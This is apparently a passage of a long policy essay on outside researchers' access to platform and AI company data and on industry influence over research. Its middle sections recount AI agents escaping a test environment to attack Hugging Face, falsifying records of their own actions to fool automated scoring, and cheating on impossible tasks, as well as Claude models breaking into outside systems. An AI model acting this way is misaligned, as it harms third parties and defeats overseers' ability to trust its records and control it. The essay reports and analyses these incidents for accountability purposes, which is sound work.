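The timing also weakened Facebook's case. It acted eight months after its own deadline, which was a long time to wait if the extension was a real danger to users. Facebook said it had spent that time looking for a solution. The researchers told Gizmodo that Facebook closed their accounts within hours of learning that they planned to study the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. That is their account, and it doesn't prove a motive.

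Cambridge Analytica is a good reason to be careful with academics, but it doesn't support what Facebook did here. Most of Kogan's data was about people who didn't know he was collecting it, and he got it through an access system that Facebook had built and approved. The Ad Observatory's volunteers installed a tool to share the ads on their own screens, and anyone could inspect its code. The scandal is mainly an argument for monitoring what approved researchers do with sensitive data, and so for the secure rooms and audits that came later.

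### AlgorithmWatch and Instagram

Facebook also stopped a similar project in Germany, without closing any accounts. From March 2020, about 1,500 volunteers installed a browser add-on from the non-profit AlgorithmWatch that copied their Instagram feeds. AlgorithmWatch found that Instagram probably favoured photos that showed more skin, and that politicians were likely to reach more people if they left text out of their pictures. Facebook denied both claims and said the research had several flaws, but it didn't name any, so AlgorithmWatch couldn't answer the criticism.

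In May 2021 Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that the project broke the company's terms and European privacy law, and that Facebook would have to move to "more formal engagement" if they couldn't resolve the matter. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat to sue and ended the project on 13 July. A Facebook spokesperson told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the company had not threatened to sue and had been looking for a way for the project to continue.

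The privacy objection was a little stronger than in the American case. Volunteers' feeds included pictures from people who hadn't joined the project, and these reached AlgorithmWatch's server before its software deleted them. A regulator might have asked the group to delete the pictures on the volunteer's own computer instead, a modest technical change. But a small non-profit was left to decide whether to risk a court case against a company worth a trillion dollars, and it gave up without anyone deciding who was right.

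### Twitter and CrowdTangle

Researchers have also lost tools that the companies themselves provided. For years, Twitter was the easiest platform to study. From 2021, approved academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. Elon Musk bought the company, which he later renamed X, in October 2022 and ended free access within months. The closest paid replacements started at $42,000 a month. In a 2023 survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, researchers reported that 30 projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled, and 27 had moved to other platforms.

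Musk said that scammers and bots were abusing the free service. They may well have been, but that was no reason to start charging academics whom Twitter had already checked. A simpler explanation is that the company was losing money and its data had become valuable, particularly to AI developers. A private company may charge for its data, and researchers who had planned several years of work around free access had no contract to prevent it. The new owner had no reason to feel bound by the previous policy.

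CrowdTangle, which Facebook bought in 2016, lasted longer. Journalists and researchers used the tool to see which public posts were attracting the most reactions. In 2020 a New York Times reporter began using it to publish daily lists of the most popular links on Facebook, and right-wing commentators often dominated them. Facebook objected that reactions don't show how many people see a post. It broke up the CrowdTangle team in 2021, stopped accepting new users in 2022, and closed the tool in August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election.

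Meta's complaint about the lists was correct, because a post that makes a few people furious can collect more comments than one that millions read and forget. But the company could have fixed the problem by adding view counts, which it already had. AlgorithmWatch's *Facebook's gutting of CrowdTangle* criticised the company for keeping such figures from outsiders, and argued that it shut down projects once they began to reveal things it disliked.

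Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which is better in some respects because it includes view counts and comments. But researchers have to apply for access, and most newsrooms aren't eligible. That Meta built a richer tool suggests it didn't close CrowdTangle purely to hide its data, though the people who had embarrassed the company most were largely the ones who lost access.

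### X's lawsuit

X went further and in 2023 filed a lawsuit in California against the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the group that later tested ChatGPT by posing as teenagers. CCDH had reported that X left hateful posts up, including posts from paying subscribers. X said that CCDH had violated X's terms of service and a federal hacking law by collecting tweets, and it wanted compensation for losing advertisers.

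X sued CCDH mainly over how it had obtained the data, but sought damages for the effect of publishing the findings. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false. Nayar, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that X was really trying to hold CCDH liable for the public controversy around its reports.

Judge Charles Breyer agreed. In March 2024 he used a California law against lawsuits that punish people for speaking out to dismiss the case, which he said was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech" (Fortune, 2024). At an earlier hearing, he had also questioned X's claim for lost advertising, telling its lawyer that X could recover those losses only if CCDH could have foreseen them when it agreed to X's terms, according to MediaPost's *Musk Battles Hate Speech Researchers*.

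X appealed, and the appeal judges also seemed sceptical at a hearing in autumn 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that one questioned the damages claim and another doubted that the defendants could be liable for publishing true information. The court doesn't appear to have ruled by early December.

The dismissal is encouraging for people who test chatbots, whose findings a company might also blame for lost customers. Gurakar, also at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, calls it a win for the transparency of social media companies. But the case has taken more than three years so far, and a smaller group might have run out of money. The ruling also doesn't protect everyone who breaks a website's terms. A company that sued only for the cost of the scraping might do better, and the law is less protective in many other places.

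### Meta's pilot on teenage well-being

The Meta scheme most relevant to chatbot research is small. In July 2024 Meta and the Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that promotes transparent research, invited academics to study Instagram and the well-being of young people. The researchers would recruit their own participants and ask them to share their Instagram data, which the researchers could combine with surveys about mood and friendships.

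The design fixes several earlier problems. An independent editorial board chooses the studies, and the Center for Open Science promises that Meta's only role will be to respond to requests for data. Reviewers assess each study's plan before anyone knows the results, so publication doesn't depend on whether the findings are exciting or welcome. Researchers work in a data clean room run by CASD, a French organisation that specialises in sensitive data.

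The data is limited, though. Researchers can learn how much a teenager uses Instagram and how many accounts they follow, for up to six months, but according to an article on Media Street, Meta won't share the content of posts, comments or messages. A study could find that heavy users are unhappier, but it couldn't show whether they spent their time looking at diet posts or talking to friends. The call for proposals also focuses on associations, including how Instagram compares with other possible influences on teenagers' health, a comparison Meta would probably like people to make.

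So far the pilot has produced little that the public can see. The Center planned to choose up to seven projects and tell the winners in October 2024. More than a year later, its page about the pilot still didn't list any chosen studies or results. Meta was still advertising the pilot in November 2025, according to a copy of its page kept by GESIS. Research with teenagers is slow because it needs ethics approval and parents' consent, so the silence doesn't mean Meta has blocked anything. But the Center promised to report on the projects as openly as possible, so it should at least say how many are running.

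### What would make access to chats last

AI companies have a stronger privacy argument than Facebook had, since chats are far more private than political ads. A tool like CrowdTangle that let outsiders search chats would be a terrible idea. Adding random noise to the data, as Facebook did, can protect counts, but it can't make a conversation anonymous. An error of 1,000 would change OpenAI's weekly estimate of about 630,000 users with possible psychosis or mania by under 0.2%, but it could ruin a count of 15-year-olds in a small country.

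Donated chats raise fewer privacy concerns than the browser extensions Facebook objected to. Facebook could point to other account holders whose data the extensions might collect, but most chats have only one human participant, who can agree to share them. People do write about their husbands, patients and friends, so researchers should remove names before reading. With that precaution, an AI company would have little reason to stop users from giving their own conversations to a university.

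Privacy also makes it harder to catch a company's mistakes. Giglietto found Facebook's error by comparing its dataset with something public, but private chats have no public counterpart. Researchers could solve this by planting conversations. Before a company draws its sample, an intermediary could create accounts for a few hundred varied, invented users and reveal them only after the data arrives. If the company had agreed to supply every conversation from a certain week and half of the planted ones were missing, everyone would know the data was incomplete. The company should also give researchers a dated list of changes to its models and safeguards during the study, so that they don't repeat the problem with Meta's emergency measures.

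None of this helps if the company can simply end the arrangement. Most of the access that researchers lost was a favour, and even Social Science One could do no more than complain when the data was late. An AI company that wants people to believe its promises should sign a contract with an independent intermediary, lasting perhaps five years, that it can't cancel because of what researchers find. The contract should include these terms:

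- The company must give a year's notice before it closes a tool or changes its price, and must let approved studies finish.
- It may suspend access at once if there is a data breach, but a neutral reviewer decides within 30 days whether the suspension continues.
- It pays the full cost in advance into a fund that the intermediary controls, and loses the money if it withdraws early.
- It will not sue researchers for losses that result from publishing accurate findings.
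- Any new owner of the company must keep to the same terms.

The last of these would have mattered most at Twitter. The advance payment is probably the most important in general, because it makes withdrawal expensive when a company is most tempted to withdraw. A rich company might still decide that stopping a damaging study was worth the cost. In Europe, it would have less choice about services that Article 40 covers, since only a regulator can end a vetted researcher's access to them.

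A contract also doesn't protect researchers who aren't party to it, such as those at the Ad Observatory and AlgorithmWatch. They collected data independently because they didn't trust the company to select it for them, and Facebook's mistake with Social Science One suggests that their distrust was reasonable. Companies should therefore combine a long contract with a safe harbour for research that uses donated chats and test accounts. If the contracted and independent research disagree, the company's own data may well be wrong.

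## Can a company set the scope of an independent investigation? The Hugging Face case

A company can agree by contract to give researchers a sample of chats every month for five years. But when an accident happens, nobody knows in advance which records will matter. Someone has to decide which dates, systems and questions an outside inquiry will cover, and the company that holds the records is also the one under suspicion.

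In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 700 agents were involved, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its agents were responsible.

The agents weren't a product on sale, so this case differs from one where a chatbot harms its users, but they did harm an organization that had no part in the test. The investigators also published the terms they worked under, which OpenAI's usual testing contract would have kept confidential.

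### METR's proposed standard

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI took responsibility, METR proposed a way to investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log cases in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth. METR also wants independent researchers to lead this work or at least review it closely.

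The investigators would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and ask whether the company's planned fixes would deal with it.

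To answer these questions, METR asks that investigators be allowed to run the models themselves, interview staff, search the training data for earlier cases, and read complete transcripts of what each agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower first inquiry could give the public some basic facts sooner.

### What OpenAI agreed to

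The next day, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, agreed with OpenAI on a much narrower inquiry. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

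They agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test had contributed. The first six resemble questions on METR's list, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The seventh question was fair, because the test's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks can't be solved in the intended way, and agents given an impossible task tended to look for ways to cheat. But it was the only question about causes, and it concerned the test rather than how OpenAI had trained the agents. The investigators still put some responsibility on OpenAI, pointing out that it had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, some with enough budget to run for days.

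OpenAI set the period to run from 26 June, when it said a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems, to 13 July, when it said the last significant attack on Hugging Face took place. Hugging Face's own account supports the end date. The agreement didn't allow the investigators to check the start date, and nearly all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

METR took no payment, as is its usual policy, but the investigators used about $400,000 of free API credits to analyse the data. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

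The investigators also couldn't test the main model, an unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. That was a sensible precaution with a system that had just broken into another company, but it meant the investigators couldn't find out whether the model would do the same thing again, or something worse.

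OpenAI could redact any non-public information. The investigators' private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only 30 of these quotations in the public version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked the paraphrases. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. By contrast, when OpenAI reviewed METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR could still say that the report's tone hadn't changed.

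The authors stand by their conclusions, but they admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in, and that this worry affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

### The redaction summary statement

OpenAI agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, which helps readers judge how much OpenAI's control mattered. Without that agreement, readers might never have learned who chose the dates.

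The other is the redaction summary statement, a sentence at the top of the report saying that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions apart from the redactions noted in the text. The investigators and OpenAI tried to agree on a description of each redaction, to be printed where it occurred. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important redaction, the investigators could not honestly have printed the statement.

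METR had used the same approach in May for its pilot with four companies. The approach is more credible because the answer isn't always reassuring, as METR showed in its heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic's research.

But the statement covers only information important to the investigators' conclusions, and the agreed scope limits what they can draw conclusions about. Suppose OpenAI's staff had ignored an alarm and the company had removed a sentence about it. The statement would still have been true, because the effectiveness of safeguards was out of scope and the investigators had no conclusion about alarms.

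### How the findings changed

On the first visit, from 29 to 31 July, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. The full record of the agents' messages to each other arrived late on the last day. The investigators wrote in their draft that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. If OpenAI had held them to the original two days, the public would have had little more than that inconclusive draft.

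On 3 August the investigators proposed a much broader set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it, saying that collecting everything would take substantially longer. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August to study the data they already had.

During that second round of work, they measured how much of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found the author in only three cases. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. OpenAI had selected the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. Although that is a reasonable way to find intruders, it is a poor way to learn what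 else the agents were doing.

To its credit, OpenAI then supplied far more. On the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it gave the investigators about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had chosen the transcripts with a simple search that the investigators could understand and check. The investigators took another sample of 100 messages and linked 99 of them to an agent in the new set, so the agents still missing probably accounted for no more than about 5% of the messages.

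The new data changed the answer about concealment. The investigators found that agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. An earlier search for deception had missed these cases. The cases they found were all small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the test's automated scoring, not people. The investigators also learned that a word they had taken for the name of a project phase was the name of an agent that had organised much of the others' work.

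Three people couldn't read 1,300 transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that was itself responsible for about 5% of the agents in the incident. The online edition of Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) warns that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it read about. The investigators found no case in which Sol lied to them but couldn't rule it out. Another company's model could have rechecked a sample of the transcripts, although OpenAI would have had to let a rival's system read them.

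### What the agreement left out

The inquiry answered most of METR's questions about what the agents did, but none about how training had shaped them.

| METR's July proposal | The Hugging Face inquiry |
|---|---|
| Which models took part | Answered |
| How the agents' reasoning changed | Answered |
| Whether agents deceived people or colluded | Answered |
| Whether they would have done something worse | Out of scope |
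| How training led to the behaviour | Out of scope |
| Whether the company's fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Ability to run the models | Only the one with the smaller part |
| Complete transcripts | Nearly complete by the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Weeks or months for a full inquiry | Six days on the premises |

The agreement also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had spread, whether similar incidents had happened before, and whether OpenAI's own investigation was sound. It excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training from May and their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, both of which OpenAI had reported publicly.

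The public has to rely on OpenAI for most of this. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company's 37-page report covers the time before and after the attack but leaves out the exact prompt its staff gave the agents. OpenAI saw several of the outside investigators' drafts, but they didn't see OpenAI's report before both reports came out on 26 August, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job.

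Hugging Face could at least consult its own records, and it had published a technical account in July. Most people harmed by an AI agent would have much less information. Someone whose files were deleted by an agent may not know which company's model it was using.

### An excellent precedent?

The investigators had some good reasons to write that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for independent work of this kind. OpenAI brought them in during its own investigation, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and twice invited them back to deal with weaknesses they had found. Their main complaint about the data was that it was incomplete, which OpenAI largely fixed. The narrow scope also let them publish within a month, and METR's own proposal had allowed for quick inquiries into the basic facts.

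Critics, including Redwood's own chief executive, replied that the inquiry had missed perhaps the most important events. *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, describes what may have happened outside the agreed dates. Beforehand, models were training while agents had an active message board, which could have reinforced the bad behaviour. Afterwards, on 19 July, an even more capable model broke into systems inside OpenAI.

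The critics are right about what matters most. An account of one week can show how hundreds of agents came to attack a company, but preventing another attack requires knowing why they were inclined to, and most of the evidence for that is in their earlier training. A later break-in by a stronger model is also a better guide to future danger than an earlier one by a weaker model. None of this makes the findings about 7 to 13 July less reliable.

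OpenAI itself disclosed the events in May and after 13 July, and Forlini reports that it admitted some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also accurately describes the outside work as an assessment of model behaviour. It would therefore be unfair to conclude that OpenAI chose the dates to hide its failures. But the public learns from an admission only what the company has noticed and decided to share. And if other companies follow this precedent, some may choose their dates to hide failures.

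### METR's inquiry at Anthropic

METR's next inquiry has broader terms. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but someone had set up the tests wrongly. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* announced that Anthropic was planning an independent review with METR. Anthropic and METR signed an agreement in September.

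According to Anthropic, the agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it, so two of the main limits on the OpenAI inquiry don't apply here. Anthropic doesn't say in its summary whether it can redact the report, so METR could still find good evidence that it can't publish.

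Preparing for the inquiry led Anthropic to discover a fourth incident. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic found a set that its original scan of about 141,000 had missed. The set contained the fourth incident, from January 2026, which METR will also investigate. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic also corrected its first explanation. In July it suggested that its models attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. After a longer analysis, it concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief, despite considerable evidence that the targets were real. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. A company can be wrong about its own incident without hiding anything. An inquiry limited to the three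 incidents and dates in Anthropic's first announcement would have missed a fourth incident.

Anthropic published the transcript of the incident that worried it most, so that others could build on its analysis. That gives outsiders much more to check than the 30 quotations OpenAI allowed.

METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from this inquiry by early December. An eight-week agreement that began in September would have ended by late November, but the two sides may have extended it. METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research and the October review by Jurkovic and colleagues were separate from this inquiry.

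### Terms that would have to change

The OpenAI inquiry was independent in that the investigators reached their own conclusions about the evidence they had. It would have needed different terms to be an independent investigation of the whole incident.

The most important change would be to let investigators add to the company's proposed dates and questions as they find new evidence. The company can propose the first set, since it knows most about the incident at the start. If it refuses an addition, the investigators should be able to publish its reasons. At OpenAI, they could then have asked for the training records from May and the transcripts from 19 July.

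Investigators should also be able to check that the data is complete before they publish. Tracing 100 messages to their authors took little effort and exposed a gap that would have spoiled the report. An agreement should require the company to preserve all its records from the day it discovers the incident, and to fill any gaps the investigators find. The investigators should also decide when they have had enough time, whereas at OpenAI the second and third visits depended on an invitation.

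A right to redact anything non-public is too broad, because almost everything about an internal incident is non-public. The company should be able to remove only a short list of things, such as security details that attackers could use, personal data and genuine trade secrets, and a neutral person should settle disputes. OpenAI has a fair claim to protect its training methods, but the neutral person could read the removed passages and tell the public whether they bear on the cause of the incident.

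If the company has locked away the main model for safety, it should keep a copy that investigators can test under supervision. Otherwise nobody outside the company can find out whether the model would have done something worse.

The hardest term to change is who makes the agreement. After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency, decides what to investigate and can subpoena the airline's records. No agency has similar powers over AI companies for incidents like this one, so for now outsiders get only the terms the company agrees to. Even so, a company could let the people it harmed add questions. OpenAI added a question about the test, and Hugging Face might well have asked whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop the next attack.

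## Does dependence on companies bias research?

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack took no money from OpenAI, but worries about putting off other companies still affected some of what they wrote. Refusing payment removes only one of the ways researchers can depend on companies. It is harder to show that dependence changes what researchers find. The best evidence comes from medicine. Studies of technology research have mostly counted researchers' ties to companies without measuring the effect on results.

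### Four routes to capture

Capture can happen through money, access, careers or selection.

An evaluator that gets much of its income from one company has a reason not to upset that company. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its books. Andersen ignored signs of fraud rather than risk losing the client.

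A researcher who takes no money from a company may still need its data or models for her next paper. METR admits that its need for good relationships with companies influenced the design of its pilot with four of them, including the companies' right to leave without public notice.

A company can also steer research by leaving information out of the data it shares, as Meta did when it excluded the content of posts from its pilot on teenage well-being. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that Meta's internal research had found that content related to eating disorders made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body image issues, compared with 3.3% for other teenagers. Researchers in the pilot could not discover this without the content of posts, however independent they were.

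Evaluators may have a personal stake in a company they evaluate because they hope to work there later or still own shares in it. Koivula and Tlaie note that people who leave AI companies usually can't sell their shares for some time. But experience inside a company is also useful. Steven Adler and Miles Brundage both left OpenAI and later worked on the *Frontier AI Auditing* proposal. At least one METR researcher has moved to OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone softened a report, but an evaluator who expects to join a company has a reason to avoid offending it.

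The company's choice of whom to support can bias research even if no researcher ever feels any pressure.

### How selection works

In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner use the history of medicine and a formal model to argue that company funding can bias a whole field without corrupting any individual. They assume only that researchers use different methods and that the field rewards success. A company supports the researchers whose methods tend to favour its product. With more money, these researchers publish more, get better jobs and train more students, so their methods spread.

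According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeats were safe and effective, and many of those scientists became leaders in the field. In 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths.

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Ten groups study a harm that a chatbot actually causes. Five of them read complete chat histories and detect the harm 80% of the time. The other five test one question at a time and detect it 20% of the time. If each group publishes one paper, we would expect five of the ten papers to report the harm, four from the groups that read complete histories and one from the others.

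Now suppose the company gives access to the second five groups, and this triples their output. They publish 15 papers, of which three report the harm. Together with the four from the other groups, that makes 7 out of 20, or 35%. Anyone who counted papers would think the evidence of harm had weakened, though nobody changed a finding. In general, if access multiplies the second five groups' output by *k*, then

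share of papers reporting harm = (0.8 + 0.2*k*) / (1 + *k*).

At ten times the output, the share falls to about 25%.

This can happen without the company intending it. The company might choose the second five groups because their tests are quick, or because it thinks their method is better, and sometimes it will be right. If the harm didn't exist and the first five groups were raising false alarms, the same choice would make the published record more accurate. So to tell whether a company's selection is harmful, outsiders have to compare the methods as well as look at whom the company supports, ideally by trying both methods on cases where they already know the answer.

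Independent money may not undo the damage, and Holman and Bruner question whether it solves the problem. Suppose a charity pays for 20 more papers in the example. If it divides the money in proportion to past publications, which many funders treat as a sign of merit, the second five groups write 15 of the new papers and the share reporting harm stays at 35%. An equal split raises the share only to 42.5%. To bring it back to half, the charity would have to give 15 of the 20 papers to the groups that the company passed over.

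### Evidence from drug trials

The best evidence that company support is associated with favourable findings is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, a network that assesses medical research. It combined 75 papers that compared trials sponsored by drug and device companies with other trials. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

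| Finding | Likelihood in company-sponsored trials, relative to others | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on whether the treatment works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusion agrees with results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

If half of the other trials found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64% of company trials did. Yet the company trials did no worse on most standard checks for bias, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who gets which treatment. A reader who relied on these checks would therefore miss the problem.

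Part of the difference may be innocent, because companies have good reason to fund trials of drugs they already expect to work. But that wouldn't explain why the conclusions of company-funded trials matched the trials' own results less often.

The review is much less informative about harms, which matter most for research on chatbots. Only four papers compared results on harms, and Cochrane rates that evidence as very low quality. Company trials could be anywhere from about a third less likely to nearly three times as likely as other trials to report favourable results on harms.

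The degree of company involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 company-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that companies paid for alone and in 80% of those with mixed funding. Doctors probably cite successful trials more, so both figures are likely to be higher than for trials in general. The gap between them could reflect greater company control leading to more favourable results, but it might also arise because companies share the cost of riskier trials.

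### Evidence from technology research

In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) compare technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's. They looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52%) had received a grant or award from a large technology company at some point. Among professors who had published on AI ethics, 19 of 33 (58%) had.

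Companies have funded 58% of the AI ethics researchers whose funding is known. The share is the same for professors who work on AI in general, so companies don't seem to have singled out the ethicists. The funding of another 16 ethics researchers could not be determined, so the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%. A broader count that includes student fellowships and past jobs reaches 32 of 33, but it treats an old internship the same as a large current grant.

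These figures show that ties are common, but they don't directly measure bias, because Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote. They say that they can't prove any intention to influence academics. The public knows what the tobacco industry intended only because lawsuits exposed its documents. The industry's research council had looked for studies that attributed lung cancer to other causes, including keeping birds as pets.

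Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, came closer to measuring bias. They collected 295 papers about social media from Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals, and searched public records for each author's ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. A tie meant that the author had received funding from the company, worked for it or worked with its employees in the three to five years for which the journals require disclosure.

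Public records showed company ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% gave readers any sign of one. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie. The true figures are probably higher, because public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked the CVs of academics who had edited the papers, they found that public data included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded those academics.

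Company support was also concentrated. About a fifth of the 1,210 authors had a tie, and a tenth of them accounted for 79% of all support, measured in years. Almost all authors with six or more of these papers had a tie. About a third of the papers edited by academics had an editor with a tie, and none of those ties appeared in the published papers. The team estimates that about 80% of papers had a tie through an author, editor or reviewer, but this figure is less reliable because it extrapolates from 82 reviewers who had agreed to be named.

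The most direct sign of bias is the choice of topics. Ties to companies were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation, and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. This pattern would result if companies selected which research to support, since studies of users are less likely to blame the product. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported people who already had convenient ones. Companies may also be drawn to researchers who are already prominent, rather than making them prominent through support.

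Ties were about as common in research on mental health, the topic closest to chatbot research, as in the sample overall. The study did not check whether researchers with ties reported less harm than others studying the same topic, so it does not prove that they do.

The 2025 paper gives an example of how results can be biased without anyone falsifying them. Meta's researchers counted a benefit to well-being as statistically significant at a lenient threshold of 10%, while the 2020 election studies used a stricter test, under which an apparent effect on votes for Trump was not significant. The stricter test was good practice for a project that measured many outcomes, but using a looser one for favorable results is a problem.

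### A resignation at OpenAI

In September 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises reporting by Wired, says he wrote in a farewell message that the team was torn between serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Unnamed sources said OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses.

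Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that the company should not avoid hard subjects. But he wrote that because it also puts AI into the world, people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes". A spokesperson said OpenAI had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist in 2024.

Both sides could be right, since a larger team can publish more and still avoid certain subjects. Kwon's argument gives OpenAI a good reason to act on bad news, but not to withhold it. Still, nobody has made public a study that OpenAI suppressed, so outsiders can't judge whether any findings it held back were sound. Cunningham's complaint does resemble one Brundage made when he left in October 2024. Brundage said it had become hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving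 its staff elsewhere in the company.

This dispute was about employees, but it affects outside researchers too. If OpenAI's economists feel pressure to prefer good news, they may pass some of that pressure on when they comment on work from the Economic Research Exchange.

Cunningham now works at METR. He co-authored research at OpenAI on how people use ChatGPT, according to his METR staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*. He knows how a company handles such data, which is useful to METR, but METR also has to consider whether he would judge his former employer too kindly or too harshly.

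### Damaging findings and the cost of staying outside

Defenders of cooperation can point to many damaging findings by researchers with company ties, such as the MIT trial with OpenAI that linked heavy use of ChatGPT to loneliness. METR's *Updates* lists two more from 2026. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI, with similar results.

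These cases show that researchers who depend on companies sometimes publish findings the companies dislike, but not that the research as a whole is unbiased. In the invented example, the groups with company access published three of the seven papers that reported harm. A company may also be more open to research that finds a security hole it can fix than to research that finds its most popular product makes people lonelier.

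Refusing access also biases research, because researchers then study what they can see from outside. Bak-Coleman and colleagues (2025) argue that social media companies shared some data on what users did but very little on how their algorithms worked. Research therefore concentrated on users, which may have made users look more responsible for the platforms' problems than they were.

Researchers outside the companies could overestimate the overall harm of chatbots because they rarely see the conversations that helped people. They could also underestimate it by missing harms that no tester or reporter has thought to look for.

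Researchers disagree about how far academia should separate from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla favour ending or sharply reducing financial relationships, and think disclosing them only tells people that a problem exists. Bak-Coleman and colleagues reject complete separation because researchers would lose data they can't get any other way. The second view seems right for research on the harms of deployed products, at least until the law gives researchers access to the data. But the need for data doesn't justify taking a company's money.

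### Refusing payment

METR takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of the leading ones. It still secured commitments of about $71 million in the six months before August 2026. Smaller groups may find it harder to raise money under these rules. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes that it has to compete with AI companies for staff, so refusing their money makes hiring harder even for METR.

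An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies still depends on them for access, as METR does when it uses their models for free. It also becomes more dependent on donors, who have their own views about which dangers matter. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI progress, lists a single grant of $22.7 million from the foundation Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch deserves credit for publishing the amount, but a group that relies so heavily on one donor would find it hard to displease that donor.

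### Pooled funds and joint funding

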